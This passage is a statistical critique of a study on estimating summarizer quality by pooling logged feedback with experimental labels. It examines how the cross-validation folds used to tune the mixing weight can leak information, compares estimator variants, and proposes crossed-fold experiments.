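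In the plain averages, the pooled estimator has exactly the same error as using logs only at every budget, including 800 labels, where the calculation above predicts the strongest pull. The simplest explanation is that cross-validation chose λ = 1, or a value very close to it, almost every time.

That may have been a reasonable choice. The logs-only estimator has a lower error than the experiment-only estimator at all three budgets. With 800 labels the errors are 0.0479 and 0.0604, and if they were independent, the best mixture of the two predictions would have an error of about 0.037. The gain from mixing shrinks as the errors become more correlated, and it disappears once their correlation reaches 0.0479/0.0604, or 0.79. Both estimators use the same text features, so a correlation that high is possible, and λ = 1 would then be the right choice with or without leakage.

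The form of the pooled loss may also be a cause. If the study summed squared errors instead of averaging them, the logs would dominate the fit at almost any λ. The exact match with the logs-only result is slight evidence that it did, since averaging changes the effective ridge penalty unless the program rescales it.

If λ were always 1, the pooled and logs-only estimators would make the same predictions and get the same correction, so their errors in the doubly robust columns would match. With 100 labels, the pooled error is 0.0724 and the logs-only error is 0.0459. Some of the cross-fitted versions must therefore have used the experiment, perhaps because the program chose λ again within each split. Jin and Syrgkanis do not report the λ values for this estimator, so this cannot be checked.

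Compressed features gives by far the best model values at all three budgets but has the worst regret rank. It uses default settings, so folds affect neither result.

For most estimators, the doubly robust correction adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. It helps the logs-only estimator in 23 of 30 settings, but hurts the experiment-only estimator in 27 and the compressed-features estimator in 28. It helps the pooled estimator only at 800 labels.

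### Variants of the corrected estimator

Jin and Syrgkanis also compare three versions of the logs-plus-correction estimator, all tuned with model-level folds, in 24 settings with 20 or 100 labels.

- The linear version, whose correction is linear in the features learned from the extra feedback, has an average regret of 0.0357.
- The richer version, which can also use squared features, has 0.0318. This is the version in the main comparison.
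- The anchored version has 0.0326. It takes the richer correction, then rescales it and the logs-only predictor with two coefficients fitted to a λ-weighted mix of logs and experiment.

The anchored version is the only estimator whose chosen λ values are public. λ was at most 0.03 in 565 of 720 fits, including 264 where it was zero. Keeping all the logs in every fold therefore does not raise λ in general.

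However, this version lacks the imbalance described above. Even at λ = 0 it starts from the logs-only predictor, which was fitted to logs that include the held-out models, so both ends of the scale have the advantage. The low values are therefore weak evidence about the pooled estimator, where only one end has that advantage.

The richer version led on ranking in all 24 settings but on regret in only six. The anchored version scored slightly higher on both ranking measures (0.744 against 0.736 on average) but did not lower regret.

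These regrets do not seem comparable with those in the budget table. Both use the smooth score, but something else must differ. At 20 labels the richer version averages 0.0167 in that table, so to reach 0.0318 over all 24 settings it would have to average 0.047 at 100 labels. That is hard to believe, because the estimator does better with 200 labels than with 20.

The pooled estimator also has the lowest regret in five of the six settings with 20,000 logs and 100 labels, by 0.0009 to 0.0052. It must therefore have differed from the logs-only estimator in those five settings, although the two have identical value errors at that budget.

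### The simulated and coding studies

In the simulated study, where a known formula generates the scores, pooling both sources clearly improves the estimates. The pooled estimator's average value error is 0.0212, compared with 0.0268 for logs only and 0.0303 for experiment only. An ideal mixture of two independent estimates with the last two errors would reach about 0.020. The pooled estimator also has the lowest regret in 12 of 24 settings.

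Two differences between the studies might explain this contrast with the real summaries. The simulated study has thousands of articles, so few outputs in the experiment should also be in the logs, and Jin and Syrgkanis describe model-level tuning of λ only for the real benchmarks. But the scores, features and label noise also differ, and any of these could explain the result. Even in the simulated study, the experiment-only estimator wins five of the six settings with 20,000 logs and 100 labels, by 0.0012 to 0.0016. One might expect a pooled estimator with a well-chosen λ to match it.

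The coding study uses patches that software agents wrote for real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a test set of 500 programming tasks. It has 2,000 logged records, 100 experimental records and 25 ways of scoring a patch. When the score mostly reflects whether the patch fixes the bug, either logs only or the pooled estimator has the lowest regret, and the gap between them is usually negligible. When the score mostly reflects qualities such as patch size and focus, compressed features does best. As before, a λ close to 1 would produce these near-ties, but they would also arise if both sources led to the same choice of patches.

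None of these studies compares model-level with example-level tuning. The pooled estimator's good rank is therefore evidence for the combination of pooling and tuning, but not for holding out models. Tuning with example-level folds might have given the same λ, a better one or a worse one.

### Removing held-out models from the logs

The most direct remedy is to drop the held-out models' records from the logs in each fold. Neither source has then seen the model. If the two sources' offsets on an unseen model are independent, with a typical size of 0.05, and the logs are off by a further 0.03, the best λ is

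0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0009) = 0.42

instead of 0.74. It would be lower still if the offsets were positively correlated, as seems likely with shared text features.

Removing the held-out models from the logs gives the right comparison for an evaluator who will score new models, since neither the logs nor the experimental data will contain them. For existing models, it understates the value of the logs. The final fit on 200 labels would have both logged and experimental outputs from each model, and the best λ in the table above was 0.63. Leaving the held-out models in the logs has the opposite error and overstates the logs' value.

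Dropping a model's records also changes which readers are in the logs. In the example with terse and thorough summarizers, every reader who likes short summaries picks the terse one, so without its records the logs contain only readers who like detail. An estimator that learned their taste would predict 0.5 for terse summaries, whereas one fit to the full logs would predict 0.9. The true value is 0.7, so the bias would be −0.2 in validation but +0.2 in the final fit. These biases contribute equally to squared error, but in general the two could differ in size.

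The computation required depends on the estimator. The pooled estimator already needs a new fit in every fold. The corrected and pooled-residual estimators start from a logs-only predictor and from features learned from the logs. The evaluator has to relearn both in each fold without the held-out models' data, because that data would otherwise still influence the estimates.

A milder option is to remove only the logged copies of the held-out summaries. With 40 held-out outputs and evenly spread logs, this removes about 5% of the records. It stops the estimator from memorizing those summaries but leaves the models' styles in the logs.

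### Holding out models and prompts together

Removing models does not deal with shared articles. Biologists face the same difficulty when they predict whether two molecules interact, because each example is a pair of molecules and either one can recur in other examples. *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes folds that shared no protein pairs but did share individual proteins. This overlap introduced "a huge bias" into the results. The remedy was to train only on pairs that shared no protein with the held-out fold.

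*On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* (Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of prediction, depending on which members of a pair are in the training data. For summaries, the four cases and their matching folds are as follows.

| | Article in the training data | New article |
|---|---|---|
| **Model in the training data** | Hold out examples | Hold out articles |
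| **New model** | Hold out models | Hold out both |

In the experiment, Jin and Syrgkanis tune with the folds in the lower left and then test in the upper right.

One kind of novelty can be much harder to handle than the other. Schrynemackers and colleagues predicted which regulators control which genes in an artificial network of 1,565 genes and 178 regulators. The ranking accuracy (AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.85 when the gene and the regulator were both in the training data, 0.86 when only the gene was new, 0.53 when only the regulator was new, and 0.55 when both were new. An evaluator could run the same check on summarizers to learn whether new models or new articles cause more of the error.

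An evaluator can hold out both models and articles by dividing each into K groups, then validating on each combination of one model group and one article group. For each combination, the training data contain only records from neither group. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) uses this K² scheme for cross-fitting. In *Refactor Analysis*, Hardy (2026) applies the same kind of split to tables of test results to check whether a single underlying ability predicts new respondents' answers to new questions. Hardy names AI benchmarks as one use. On 200 public datasets, the usual in-sample measures of fit were only weakly related to how well the held-out answers could be predicted.

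The scheme uses data inefficiently. With 200 labels and five groups in each direction, a round trains on about 128 labels, validates on eight and leaves 64 unused. The smaller training sets also raise λ, from 0.18 to 0.26 in the earlier example with logs off by 0.03. With fewer groups, the training sets are smaller still. In a simulation with 50 groups in each direction, *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) gives an effective training size of 25 with two folds and 37 or 38 with four.

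Eight labels from four models also give only two per model, so each model's average label is very noisy. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging each model's prediction errors across all five article groups before squaring. Each average then uses about ten labels again, and every prediction still comes from a fit that excluded both that model and that article.

Eleven values of λ would require 275 fits instead of 55. Schrynemackers and colleagues suggest that one can run only K of the K² combinations to save time, but that would use only a fifth of the labels for validation. With 20 labels, the average combination contains fewer than one label, so crossed folds are hardly worth trying.

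Balkus and colleagues extend their argument for random splits to data with two crossed groupings, provided the groups stay limited in size. This result also concerns cross-fitting, not tuning.

### An experiment that would isolate the folds

The stored summaries already allow a direct test. For each seed, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. Set aside ten articles and four of the twenty systems, and keep both out of the logs and the experiment.
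2. Draw one set of logs and one experiment from the rest, with 20, 200 or 800 labels.
3. Fit the pooled estimator on all of these data once for each candidate λ, and record its value error and regret on the ten articles, separately for the sixteen known systems and the four new ones.
4. Choose λ with each fold scheme below, using the same candidates, number of folds, loss on model averages and tie-breaking rule.
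5. Look up the recorded errors for each scheme's choice, and compare them with the lowest error that any candidate achieved.

The schemes would be

- example-level folds
- model-level folds with all logs, as published
- model-level folds with the held-out models removed from the logs
- model-level folds with the same number of randomly chosen log records removed
- article-level folds, with those articles removed from the logs
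- crossed folds, with both removed.

Removing random records controls for the amount of logged data. If removing the held-out models lowers λ but removing random records does not, the cause is the models' presence in the logs. The gap between these schemes should also widen as labels increase from 20 to 800. If both schemes still choose λ near 1 at 800 labels, correlated errors or a summed loss would be more likely explanations for the match at 0.0479. Running the whole test with both forms of the loss would distinguish between these two explanations.

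Thirty seeds may be too few. If the difference in regret between two schemes has a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds, detecting a true average difference of 0.001 with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about (2.8 × 0.005/0.001)² = 196 seeds. With 30 seeds, only differences of about 0.0026 or more could be detected reliably. The chosen λ and the value errors may be less noisy than regret on ten articles, so they could show an effect with fewer seeds.
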